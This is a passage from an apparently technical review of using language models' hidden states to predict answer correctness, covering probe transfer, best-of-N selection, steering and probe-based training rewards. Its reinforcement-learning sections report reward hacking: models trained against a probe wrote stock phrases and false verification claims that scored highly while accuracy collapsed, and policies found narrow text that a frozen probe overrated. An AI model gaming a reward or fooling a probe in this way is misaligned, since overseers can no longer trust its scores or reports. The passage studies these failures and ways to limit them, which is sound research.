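| gpt-oss-20b, causal probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.712 | 0.638 |

On a programming language the probes were not trained on, the hidden-state scores still beat confidence by about 0.04 to 0.06 for Qwen, but their lead for gpt-oss is negligible, if any. On a new benchmark, none of them clearly beats confidence, because repeated runs could differ by 0.02 and any lead is too small to distinguish from that variation.

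Much of the signal that transfers reflects problem difficulty. Among programs for the same problem, every method had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new programming language, and confidence did best for Qwen. A probe applied to Qwen after it had read the problem but before it wrote any code scored 0.891 across problems in the same language, but 0.514 among programs for the same problem.

The results are better for hidden states when predicting whether the model's verdict is right, instead of whether the program is correct. For gpt-oss in a new language, the ordinary probe scored 0.668 and the probability of the verdict scored 0.536. For Qwen, the causal probe scored 0.728 and confidence scored 0.643. Random six-dimensional subspaces did much worse, so the causal probe's advantage did not come from its small size. But this advantage disappeared on a new benchmark, where Qwen's ordinary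 probe fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. None of the methods transferred reliably in both directions.

### Training on many tasks

A general correctness direction may exist even if a probe trained on one task fails on another, because training on one task may not be enough to find it. Ying and colleagues make this argument from true and false statements given to Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others, but were close to chance, at about 0.55, on lies told to agree with a user and on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same with question answering in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, while joint training gave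 0.73 to 0.91.

However, joint training can succeed without a shared representation. Suppose the first entry of the state is 1 for correct trivia answers and 0 for wrong ones, and is always 0 in arithmetic, while the second entry does the same for arithmetic and is always 0 in trivia. A probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect on both tasks, but a probe trained only on trivia would be at chance on arithmetic. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because adding up the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

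Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. When they pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activations along it, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell slightly, while pushing along most of the specific directions raised it. The best test of transfer is to leave a task out of the training data and try the probe on it. Azizian and colleagues' probes, trained on six datasets, failed this test. Ying and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained on more than 40 datasets and reported robust transfer, so the variety of training data may matter a good deal.

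Some transfer is hard to explain by surface cues. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish–English translations, where accuracy was 0.97. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording scored 0.49 on the same transfer. But the choice of layer can reverse the result. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple factual statements almost perfectly but ranked nearly every negated statement the wrong way round, a problem that probes on middle layers didn't have.

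For reasoning, the best evidence of transfer comes from within mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH but did much worse on logic puzzles. *HSRM* (2026) trained a hidden-state scorer on one of the two mathematics datasets and used it to choose among solutions to olympiad problems. The scorer beat a small text-only verifier and came close to a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Developers of some latent reward models, which also score reasoning from hidden states, claim transfer across domains as well. Overall, there is good evidence for a correctness direction shared by related tasks, but not for one that covers every kind of correctness.

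### Likelihood on a new task

Without labels for the new task, token confidence is the safer choice, mainly because it needs no training and so can't pick up patterns that hold only in another dataset. The broadest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who tested probes across ten datasets. The probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer's tokens, and when they did, the two tasks mostly needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. This was despite two advantages that a user without labels wouldn't have. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token using the target dataset, and they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7.

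Output confidence is safer to transfer than a probe, but it isn't always accurate. Although it loses little in Campos and colleagues' transfer tests because it has almost nothing to fit, it is still much weaker on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench. It was barely above chance at identifying gpt-oss's wrong verdicts. Cho and colleagues found that probes only matched output-based scores on standard question answering but were far better on misconceptions, where the model can be confidently wrong. In the results that favour confidence, it is measured at the answer itself or through a direct question about the answer, not as the probability of a whole sequence.

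A score that needs no labels can still be unreliable. Campos and colleagues also tested EigenScore, a label-free measure of how far apart the hidden states of several sampled programs lie. It scored 0.504 at predicting which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen would solve, compared with 0.877 for confidence.

Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that fifty labelled questions, plus some for choosing the layer, can be enough to fit a useful probe to a new multiple-choice task. The same labels would also show whether a probe trained on another task ranks wrong answers above right ones, and whether either probe predicts correctness better than token confidence.

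## Hidden-state scores for choosing and steering answers

A probe that predicts correctness can improve a model's answers without changing the model's weights. One way is to sample several answers and keep the one the probe scores highest. Another, called steering, is to alter the hidden states during generation to raise the probe's score, in the hope that the answers also improve. Selection often helps, though less than a probe's AUROC might suggest, and the evidence for steering is much weaker.

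### Best-of-N selection

In *best-of-N selection*, the model writes N answers to a question and a scorer picks one. The scorer can help only on questions where those answers include both correct and wrong ones.

With two samples, the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the scorer ranks a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question with probability $a$. The chosen answer is correct if both samples are correct, or if one is and the scorer prefers it. Compared with a single sample, the gain is

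$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)a - p = p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

| Chance that one sample is correct | Gain, $a = 0.5$ | Gain, $a = 0.65$ | Gain, $a = 0.8$ | Gain, $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 7.5 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| 10% or 90% | 0 points | 2.7 points | 5.4 points | 9 points |

Xi and colleagues measured a within-question AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen3 14B on factual questions, so the gains in the second column are realistic. A score that depends only on the question has $a = 0.5$ and gives no gain, even if its AUROC over all answers is high.

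Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted correctness well at the end of the trace, but choosing traces with it was no better than choosing at random and clearly worse than a majority vote. Better choices were available, since 88% to 91% of problems had at least one correct trace among their 12.

Rare scoring errors matter more as the number of samples grows. Suppose 1% of samples are wrong answers that get the highest possible score. Then 2% of sets of two samples contain at least one such answer, compared with 47% of sets of 64. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. On AQuA, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model was right 56.6% of the time with one sample. When a reward model called Eurus chose among its answers, accuracy fell to 48.4% with 4 samples and 27.2% with 64.

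### A linear score for every token

Guo and colleagues' own scorer, SWIFT, is far smaller than a typical reward model. For each token $t$ of a solution, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector $h_t$. A linear map turns this vector into a score $r_t$ and a number $\tilde g_t$, which sets how much the token counts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tilde g_t \\ r_t\end{pmatrix} = W h_t + b, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\tilde g_t), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

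If three tokens have scores of 2, −1 and 1 and gates of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the solution's score $R$ is 1.6, while a plain average would be 0.67. In Guo and colleagues' examples, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" often had the most extreme weighted scores. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is strongest at the exact answer tokens.

Llama 3.1 8B has 33 vectors per token, counting the embedding, with 4,096 entries each. SWIFT uses two weights per entry, or about 270,000 parameters. The reward models in the comparison have 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each dataset, SWIFT's training set had eight solutions to each of 6,000 questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three models and over 4, 16 and 64 samples.

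| Dataset | SWIFT | Eurus, fine-tuned on the same data | Best of six other reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | 89.0 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| AQuA | 72.8 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Code comprehension | 71.7 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 77.8 | 73.8 |

The fine-tuned Eurus is the fairest comparison for SWIFT because it was also trained on these datasets. SWIFT beats it by 8 points on code comprehension but by only 0.6 on GSM8K. SWIFT's efficiency advantage is clearer, since it reuses vectors that the main model has already computed, and scoring therefore takes orders of magnitude less time and computation than running a reward model. However, SWIFT needs separate training for each model, and the main comparison includes neither a majority vote nor a token-confidence score.

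Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on logits instead of hidden states. On MATH, a single sample was right 45.7% of the time on average. Selecting answers with the logit version raised this to 52.8%, and using hidden states raised it to 57.5%, so the logits gave about 60% of the gain. If the logit version used the full vocabulary, it had access to nearly everything in the last layer's normalised state, so the remaining 4.7 points probably came from earlier layers or from hidden states being easier to learn from. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, a version with only four layers did almost as well as the full version, averaging 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets compared with 74.6%.

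### Choosing among latent trajectories

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) applied selection to Huginn 3.5B, a model that reasons without writing its steps. The model starts from random noise, applies the same block of layers 32 times and produces its output from the final state. Different noise produces a different sequence of states, called a *latent trajectory*, and sometimes a different answer.

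For each $t$ from 1 to 32, they trained a classifier to predict correctness from the first $t$ steps. AUROC rose over the early steps and then levelled off, near 1.0 on SVAMP (school mathematics word problems) and at about 0.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). With all 32 steps, AUROC was 0.884 on GSM8K and 0.671 on CommonsenseQA.

The SVAMP result is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could score close to 1.0 just by recognising which questions Huginn can solve. When Du and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 test questions, all of Huginn's answers were right on 486 questions and all were wrong on 454. Only 60 questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

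To choose an answer, the method works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ trajectories from different noise; the main experiments use 20.
2. Score each with the classifier, giving $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and note the highest score, $r_{\max}$.
3. Pick one trajectory at random.
4. Accept it with probability $e^{(r_i - r_{\max})/\beta}$. If it fails, return to step 3.
5. Return the answer that belongs to the accepted trajectory.

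Lowering the parameter $\beta$ makes the scores influence the choice more strongly. With two trajectories scored 0.9 and 0.6, the method chooses the higher-scoring one 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N selection, and it is already close to that at the values Du and colleagues tested, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. Latent Thinking Optimization only chooses among sampled trajectories and never updates Huginn's weights, so if all 20 trajectories lead to wrong answers, it returns a wrong answer.

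Du and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let a perfect scorer give 1 to every correct trajectory and 0 to every incorrect one. If the trained classifier's score is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect score for every sampled trajectory, the expected accuracy with the two scorers differs by at most

$$\sqrt{4\epsilon/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.025. Every correct trajectory would then have to score above 0.975 and every incorrect one below 0.025, so the guarantee applies only to classifiers that already make no mistakes. Du and colleagues argue that the classifier's high AUROC implies a small $\epsilon$, but this doesn't follow, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

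The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On GSM8K, the method raised Huginn's accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%. A majority vote reached 33.3%, selection by the model's confidence 34.2%, and selection by either of two measures of hidden-state movement at most 33.0%. On SVAMP, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.9%, and always choosing a correct answer when there was one would have given 54.6%. So the method chose correctly on about 53 of the 60 mixed questions, where a single trajectory would be right on about 31. The classifier could therefore separate answers to the same question, which its AUROC alone didn't show.

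When Huginn ran for only 16 steps, 136 questions had mixed outcomes. Compared with 32 steps, a single trajectory was right slightly less often (50.3%), but selection reached a higher accuracy (56.0%). The extra steps made the samples more alike, so the classifier had less to choose from.

For ordinary models, the classifier treats the hidden states of successive layers as the steps. These models don't start from noise, so Du and colleagues varied the trajectories by adding a different worked example to each prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

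| Model and dataset | One answer | Majority vote | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 22.3 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 26.7 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 34.7 | 36.8 | 49.0 |

The gains over a majority vote are substantial, but these tests don't include selection by confidence, which was the strongest alternative on mathematics problems with Huginn. The classifier is also much larger than SWIFT, because its two transformer layers are as wide as the main model's. For Llama 3 8B, it has roughly 370 million parameters.

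### Stopping weak traces early

A system can select answers with less compute if it drops poor attempts before they finish. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start 64 traces in parallel and score each one at every paragraph break by applying a small neural network to the last layer's hidden state. They trained the network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces from older competition problems, labelling every step with the trace's final outcome. When the graphics processor runs out of memory, the system deletes the trace with the lowest average score. It chooses the answer by a vote across the surviving traces, weighted by their scores.

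This method was more accurate than an unweighted vote over 64 complete traces in all 15 combinations of three models and five sets of tasks, by 1.8 points on average. It beat DeepConf, which stops traces with low token confidence, in 13 of the 15, by 1.5 points on average. The scorer had trained only on mathematics, but the tasks included judging whether two programs are equivalent.

To isolate the scorer's effect, Liang, Huang and colleagues also used it to weight votes over the same complete traces. For Qwen3 4B on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest, accuracy was 71.7% with the scorer's weights, 67.5% with weights from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and 65.0% with equal weights. Within each question, the scorer also ranked partial traces better than average token confidence did. But the scorer had learned from labels, unlike token confidence, and each trace was cut at a percentage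 of its steps, so a partial trace can reveal the full trace's length. Wrong traces tend to be longer, even within a question. On one problem, they averaged 42,500 tokens and correct ones 35,300.

The method also cut total running time by 45% to 70% on average, but most of this saving may depend little on hidden states. In a detailed run with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary voting took 1,256 seconds to generate text and 1,526 seconds waiting for memory. Pruning reduced generation to 1,024 seconds and eliminated the wait. Deleting traces at random whenever memory ran out would also have eliminated it. The main experiments don't include that control, which would show how much accuracy the scorer preserves.

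### Pushing hidden states towards "correct"

*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state during generation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. To steer towards correctness, researchers usually take $v$ from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average states of correct and incorrect answers.

A large enough push in any direction disturbs the model, so a change in the output doesn't show that the chosen direction matters. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered a model's narratives towards or away from social events, a random direction lowered the measured rate of such events by 6.6 points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another. The intended direction had a far larger effect, but comparing it only with an unsteered model would have mixed the two effects. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) controls for this by drawing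 a new random direction for every example, at right angles to the probe's direction.

*Latent Reward Steering* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive results. Its method compresses a middle layer's hidden state into ten numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent states with a few active features. A small reward model, trained on final answers, scores these numbers. At each token, the method calculates which change to these numbers would raise the score fastest, takes a small step in that direction and adds the corresponding change to the hidden state. In most settings, it does this only if the score is below 0.9 or the language model gave its previous token a probability below 0.72. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Open-Reasoner 7B.

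| Test | No steering | Steering at every token | Selective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| GPQA | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.4 |
| IneqMath | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

Selective steering also helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model on all six tests, while steering at every token hurt it on five. In a matched sample of 398 problems, selective steering on the larger model changed 17.3% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.8% from right to wrong. That difference is too large to be chance if Li and colleagues fixed their settings in advance.

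But the step size ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 depending on the model and the test, and Li and colleagues don't report choosing it on questions separate from the test questions. The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. If a step size with no real effect had a 10% chance of gaining three problems by luck, at least one of ten such step sizes would do so 65% of the time, assuming their results were independent.

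The comparisons also included prompting and steering at every token, but not steering in random directions. The unsteered model always chose its most probable token, which can make a model get stuck repeating itself, and any disturbance might stop the repetition. Applying a random change of the same size, at the same tokens and within the same ten dimensions, would test this. The method also uses token confidence to decide when to intervene, which is another reason not to credit the whole gain to the hidden-state reward.

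Other attempts have mostly failed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along a probe's direction at six strengths and corrected no false answers. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2, so they may not have known the answers. Yuan and colleagues got modest gains from steering, but strong steering harmed their smaller model. When they replaced the hidden states of a wrong trace with those of a correct one, only about a third of the answers were right. The seven directions in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* brought no consistent improvement, and Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found no direction that reliably helped a small arithmetic model.

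If steering along a probe's direction fails, another direction may still work, because the best direction for reading a signal can be the wrong one for changing it. Suppose correct answers raise the first entry of a two-entry state by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The noise in each entry has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two entries' noise is 0.9. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.9), since subtracting the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first. Adding this vector to a state also changes the second entry, which is unrelated to correctness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions between a probe's direction and the difference of averages. In all six main combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing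 was. Steering along the difference of averages has also failed, as when Miglani and colleagues used it to push programs towards "pass".

### Cause or by-product

A correctness signal could help cause correct answers, or it could be a by-product of the computation that produces them. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers correctly, its later steps agree with the result, and a probe detects the agreement. Adding the "agreement" direction to the hidden states of a failed attempt would raise the probe's score without redoing the multiplication.

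As with Miglani and colleagues' programs, a fixed steering vector can't supply the particular correction that each question needs. It can help only by changing a general behaviour, such as how often the model checks its work, or by bringing out an answer the model could already produce. The gains from Latent Reward Steering, if they hold up, may come about in one of these ways. According to GPT-4o's labels, the share of traces in which the model changed course after an error was 20 percentage points higher with steering, and the share in which it verified its solution was 10 points higher. In one published example, steering leads to the correct answer through an invalid proof, which suggests that a higher reward doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

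Even an intervention that makes the model reconsider may do as much harm as good. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when to interrupt a model. The model then asked a question about its own reasoning and used the reply to rewrite the step. In the more selective version, which also used a process reward model, about half of the interrupted attempts were on problems the model had been getting wrong. Accuracy on the interrupted problems rose by only 0.22 points. It rose by 19.3 points on problems the model had consistently got wrong, but fell by 13.8 points on problems it had consistently got right, which were nearly five times as numerous.

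The evidence so far suggests that the correctness signal is a by-product rather than a cause of right answers. The signal may still affect how a model responds to its own uncertainty. Steering with Kumaran and colleagues' confidence vector strongly changed how often Gemma abstained. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steering towards "unknown" turned errors into abstentions, though far more readily when the model was uncertain than when it was confidently wrong. Choosing among answers works whether or not the signal is a by-product, because it needs only a score that differs between right and wrong answers to the same question.

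## Hidden-state scores as rewards in training

Best-of-N selection and Latent Thinking Optimization leave the model's weights alone, while reinforcement learning uses a score to change them. The model writes a group of attempts at each question, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. In the leave-one-out version, attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ has the *advantage*

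$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the size of the advantage sets how strongly training pushes. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer or runs tests.

A hidden-state score could replace the verifier where none exists, or add detail to the verifier's output. But a score that is accurate when researchers only read it may become less accurate when a model is trained to raise it. A probe learns what separated right from wrong answers among those the model had already written. If the right answers often contained a certain phrase, the probe can use that phrase to rank answers. When the probe's output becomes the reward, writing the phrase earns as much reward as answering correctly, and is usually easier. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward without improving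 what it was meant to measure.

### A probe as the only reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tested this with a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. It used a single task, the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, whose answers can be checked exactly. The model has to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for no readable answer. After 100 steps of training with this verifier, the model's first answer was right 55% of the time, up from 29%.

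They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the layer-16 hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning. Its AUROC on new puzzles was about 0.98, compared with about 0.90 before the reinforcement learning, so training on verified outcomes had made the signal easier to read. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.974 and the gain was 8.6 points. The baselines were shuffled labels, random directions and a single attempt. They didn't include a score from the output probabilities or a text classifier, so these results don't show that the hidden states were the better source.

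The signal also followed the model's current answer. In 490 attempts, the model first gave a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. The scores of a probe trained at the start of each answer averaged 0.856 at the first answer and 0.154 at the last, so they gave no sign that the model still represented its earlier answer as the right one.

Yeung and Ramaswamy next used the probe's output as the entire reward. Run A started from the model already trained with the verifier, and run B started from the model before that training. They recorded the verifier's average score but did not use it in the reward.

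| Training step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

First-answer accuracy fell in both runs, although the reward alone made both look successful. In run A, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 23.6%, while the verifier's score fell by 25 points. The verifier's score probably fell less because its average includes 0.1 for every readable wrong answer. In run B, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

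### The shortcut

The model being trained learned to write text that resembled correct solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me", "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. The model trained with the verifier used at least three kinds in 15% of its attempts, and the run B model did so in every attempt. The count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness in the first model, which a probe could have learned to use, but the correlation was 0.03 in run B.

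In one attempt, run B had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84. Run A scored well in a different way, by writing many answers in one attempt, while run B usually wrote one.

The phrase counts show what changed in the text but not how much of the probe's score came from the phrases. Adding the same phrases to wrong solutions and removing them from right ones would measure that directly. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training probes on solutions rewritten in a neutral style, so that the probes can't rely on phrasing to predict correctness, but they did not try it.

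### Steering before and after the training

They also tested whether the probe's direction had begun to affect the model's answers. They added the direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with that of adding a random direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent before the probe training and after run A.

| Strength of push | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After: probe direction | After: random |
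|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

Before training, a push along the probe's direction had no consistent advantage over a random push. After training, it beat the random push by 8.3 points at strength 1, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the direction partly causal. As a control, they pushed along a second direction, from a probe on words that express confidence, and found no advantage over a random push.

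The evidence for a causal direction is weak. Without any push, the run A model was right 23.7% of the time, so pushing along the probe's direction added only 1.6 points. Most of the 8.3-point gap between the two pushes comes from the random push lowering accuracy. In the control experiment, a random push of the same strength on the same model gave 25.8% instead of 17.0%, which would remove the gap. Each test had only about 100 starting points. The collapse in accuracy is much better established than this explanation of what happened inside the model.

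### Keeping the verifier in the reward

If a verifier is available, multiplying its score by the probe's prevents most of this failure. Suppose the model makes three attempts at a puzzle. The first is right and plainly written, the second is wrong but full of stock phrases, and the third is wrong and plainly written.

| Attempt | Verifier | Probe | Advantage, probe alone | Verifier × probe | Advantage, product |
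|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 1 | 0.70 | +0.11 | 0.70 | +0.64 |
| Wrong, stock phrases | 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.54 | 0.099 | −0.26 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 0.02 | −0.38 |

When the probe score alone is the reward, training most strongly reinforces the wrong answer with the stock phrases. Using the product instead limits the reward for any wrong answer to 0.1, so training reinforces the right one.

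The protection is incomplete when every attempt is wrong. If the group contained only the second and third attempts, the product would still favour the stock phrases, by 0.079 instead of 0.79. Some training algorithms divide advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which would restore the full effect of this preference. Scoring wrong answers 0 instead of 0.1 would remove the preference. Correct attempts also get a higher reward when their probe scores are higher, so the writing style can still drift.

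In practice, Yeung and Ramaswamy saw no collapse over 100 steps. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the product and 58.3% with the verifier alone, a difference that was not significant when they counted one attempt per puzzle. In another design, the model made eight attempts and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores, with rewards from the verifier. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain, but the average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91.

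A further design uses the probe only as a *baseline*, the number subtracted from each reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j.$$

Here $r_i$ is the verifier's score and $v_j$ is the probe's score for attempt $j$. If the other attempts have probe scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the baseline is 0.8. A correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.2, and a wrong but readable one has an advantage of −0.7. An attempt's own probe score does not affect its advantage, so training does not reward raising it. Because the model samples the other attempts independently, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, though a badly calibrated probe could make individual updates noisier. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this design but did not run a comparison, so only the mathematical argument supports its safety, and its usefulness is unknown.

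### Feature rewards and a frozen reader

In runs A and B, a separate copy of the model supplied the hidden states for the probe, but the experimenters updated that copy to the latest version every round. The reward could therefore rise because the text changed or because the same text produced different hidden states. Models trained against a probe can learn to change the hidden states it receives. Scoring with a fixed copy of the original model, called a *frozen reader*, makes the reward depend only on the text.

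Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen reader to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B. Their method and a different one share the abbreviation RLFR, so it is clearer to call theirs feature rewards and the other flow rewards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims as supported or false and graded attempts to repair them. Probes on the original Gemma learned to imitate these labels. The method then works as follows:

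1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates which are false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it, and writes a reply.
3. A probe on the frozen model scores the retraction or correction.
4. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma gives in words.

After 360 training steps, the full system had 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only part of this came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. For every 100 false claims by the original model:

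| Source of the reduction | Fewer false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer before any correction | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text makes it more careful later | 35 |
| The corrections repair claims already made | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

The system also sampled 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to help select one. When the system did not insert corrections into the text as the trained model wrote, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the claim detector and inserted corrections. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from the detector and the corrections, not from the change in the model's weights.

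Scoring the first 300 steps with probes cost about \$3,800, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for Gemini with search. The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma when it graded them in words, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 samples. The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma's grading was not. Prasad and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier trained on output probabilities. Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent errors in its labels could affect both the training and the test.

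Still, they found no sign of the failure in the Stanford project. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to make fewer claims. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they were applied to the original model or the trained one.

### Text that scores too well

Freezing the model that a probe reads doesn't stop a policy from finding unusual text that the probe overrates. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured an example of this in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained Qwen3.5 4B to write coding puzzles of the right difficulty for another model, Qwen2.5 3B. A puzzle counted as useful if Qwen2.5 3B solved it in one, two or three of eight tries. Running those tries during training is slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of Qwen3.5 to predict usefulness instead. This probe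 predicts a puzzle's difficulty rather than an answer's correctness, but the problem with the reward is the same.

The probe had a balanced accuracy of only 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Training with it as the reward still raised the share of useful puzzles from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by running the solver on new puzzles. Using the solver's real results as the reward gave only 14.0% and took more than twice as many solver attempts. But about 74% of the puzzles from the probe-trained model were about one topic, sorting and ordering, while the most common topic before training made up 32%. The model that read the puzzles was a frozen copy, so it had not changed during training, and the policy had found a narrow kind of text that scored well.

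Wolf and colleagues had already given a fixed penalty to puzzles that failed an automatic validity check, so the probe ranked only valid ones. They then scored each puzzle with two probes and used the lower score as the reward. This reduced the share of puzzles on the most common topic to 69% and the share of useful puzzles to 17.3%. For a larger solver, the topic share fell from 67% to 54%, and the useful share from 12.6% to 9.8%. In a small further test, they added a probe trained on puzzles that the first probe had overrated, which kept most of the gain without the same narrowing of topics.

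With a frozen reader, the reward no longer uses the policy's own hidden states. The score comes from a text classifier built on another language model. With the same reader and probe, Mistral 7B's share of useful puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. Such a reward can be useful, but its success is not evidence that the policy has private information about its own errors.

### Flow rewards

An ordinary verifier gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so sound steps get the same credit as a mistake that follows them. *RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the verifier and adds a "flow reward" for tokens whose hidden states resemble those in good solutions.

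They measure resemblance with *flow matching*, a method for learning how to turn random noise into realistic data. For a hidden state $h$ from a good solution, they draw noise $\epsilon$ and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,h.$$

From the mixture and $t$, a small network $v$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the state, $h - \epsilon$. It also receives the hidden state of the next token as context, which the formula below leaves out for simplicity. After this training, the error for a new state,

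$$d(h) = \lVert v(x_t, t) - (h - \epsilon) \rVert^2,$$

tends to be small if the state is like those in the training data and large if it is not.

Ignoring the next token, suppose that hidden states had one entry and that it was always 2 in good solutions. With $\epsilon = 0$ and $t = 0.8$, a new state of 2 gives a mixture of 1.6. The network computes the noise as if the state were 2, which gives 0, and predicts a direction of $2 - 0 = 2$, with no error. A new state of 3 gives a mixture of 2.4. The network still computes the noise as if the state were 2, which now gives 4, and predicts $2 - 4 = -2$. The true direction is $3 - 0 = 3$, so the squared error is 25.

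The reward method rescales the errors within each attempt to lie between −1 and 1, giving $\hat d$, and ignores values smaller than $\eta = 0.6$ in size. The advantage of token $k$ becomes

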